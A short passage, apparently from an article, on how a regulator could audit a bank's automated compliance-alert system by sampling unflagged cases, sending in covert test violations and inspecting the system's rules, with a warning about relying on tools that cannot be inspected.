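That sample doesn't cover violations that raised no alert. To find those, the regulator would need to sample unflagged cases or send in test violations without telling the bank which ones they are. She could examine the records at the bank so that customers' files don't have to leave it. She also needs access to the loop's rules, including earlier versions. Wehrung warned that companies could otherwise end up relying on tools they aren't allowed to inspect to prove their compliance. A regulator who has to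 accept such a tool's results can't check them either.
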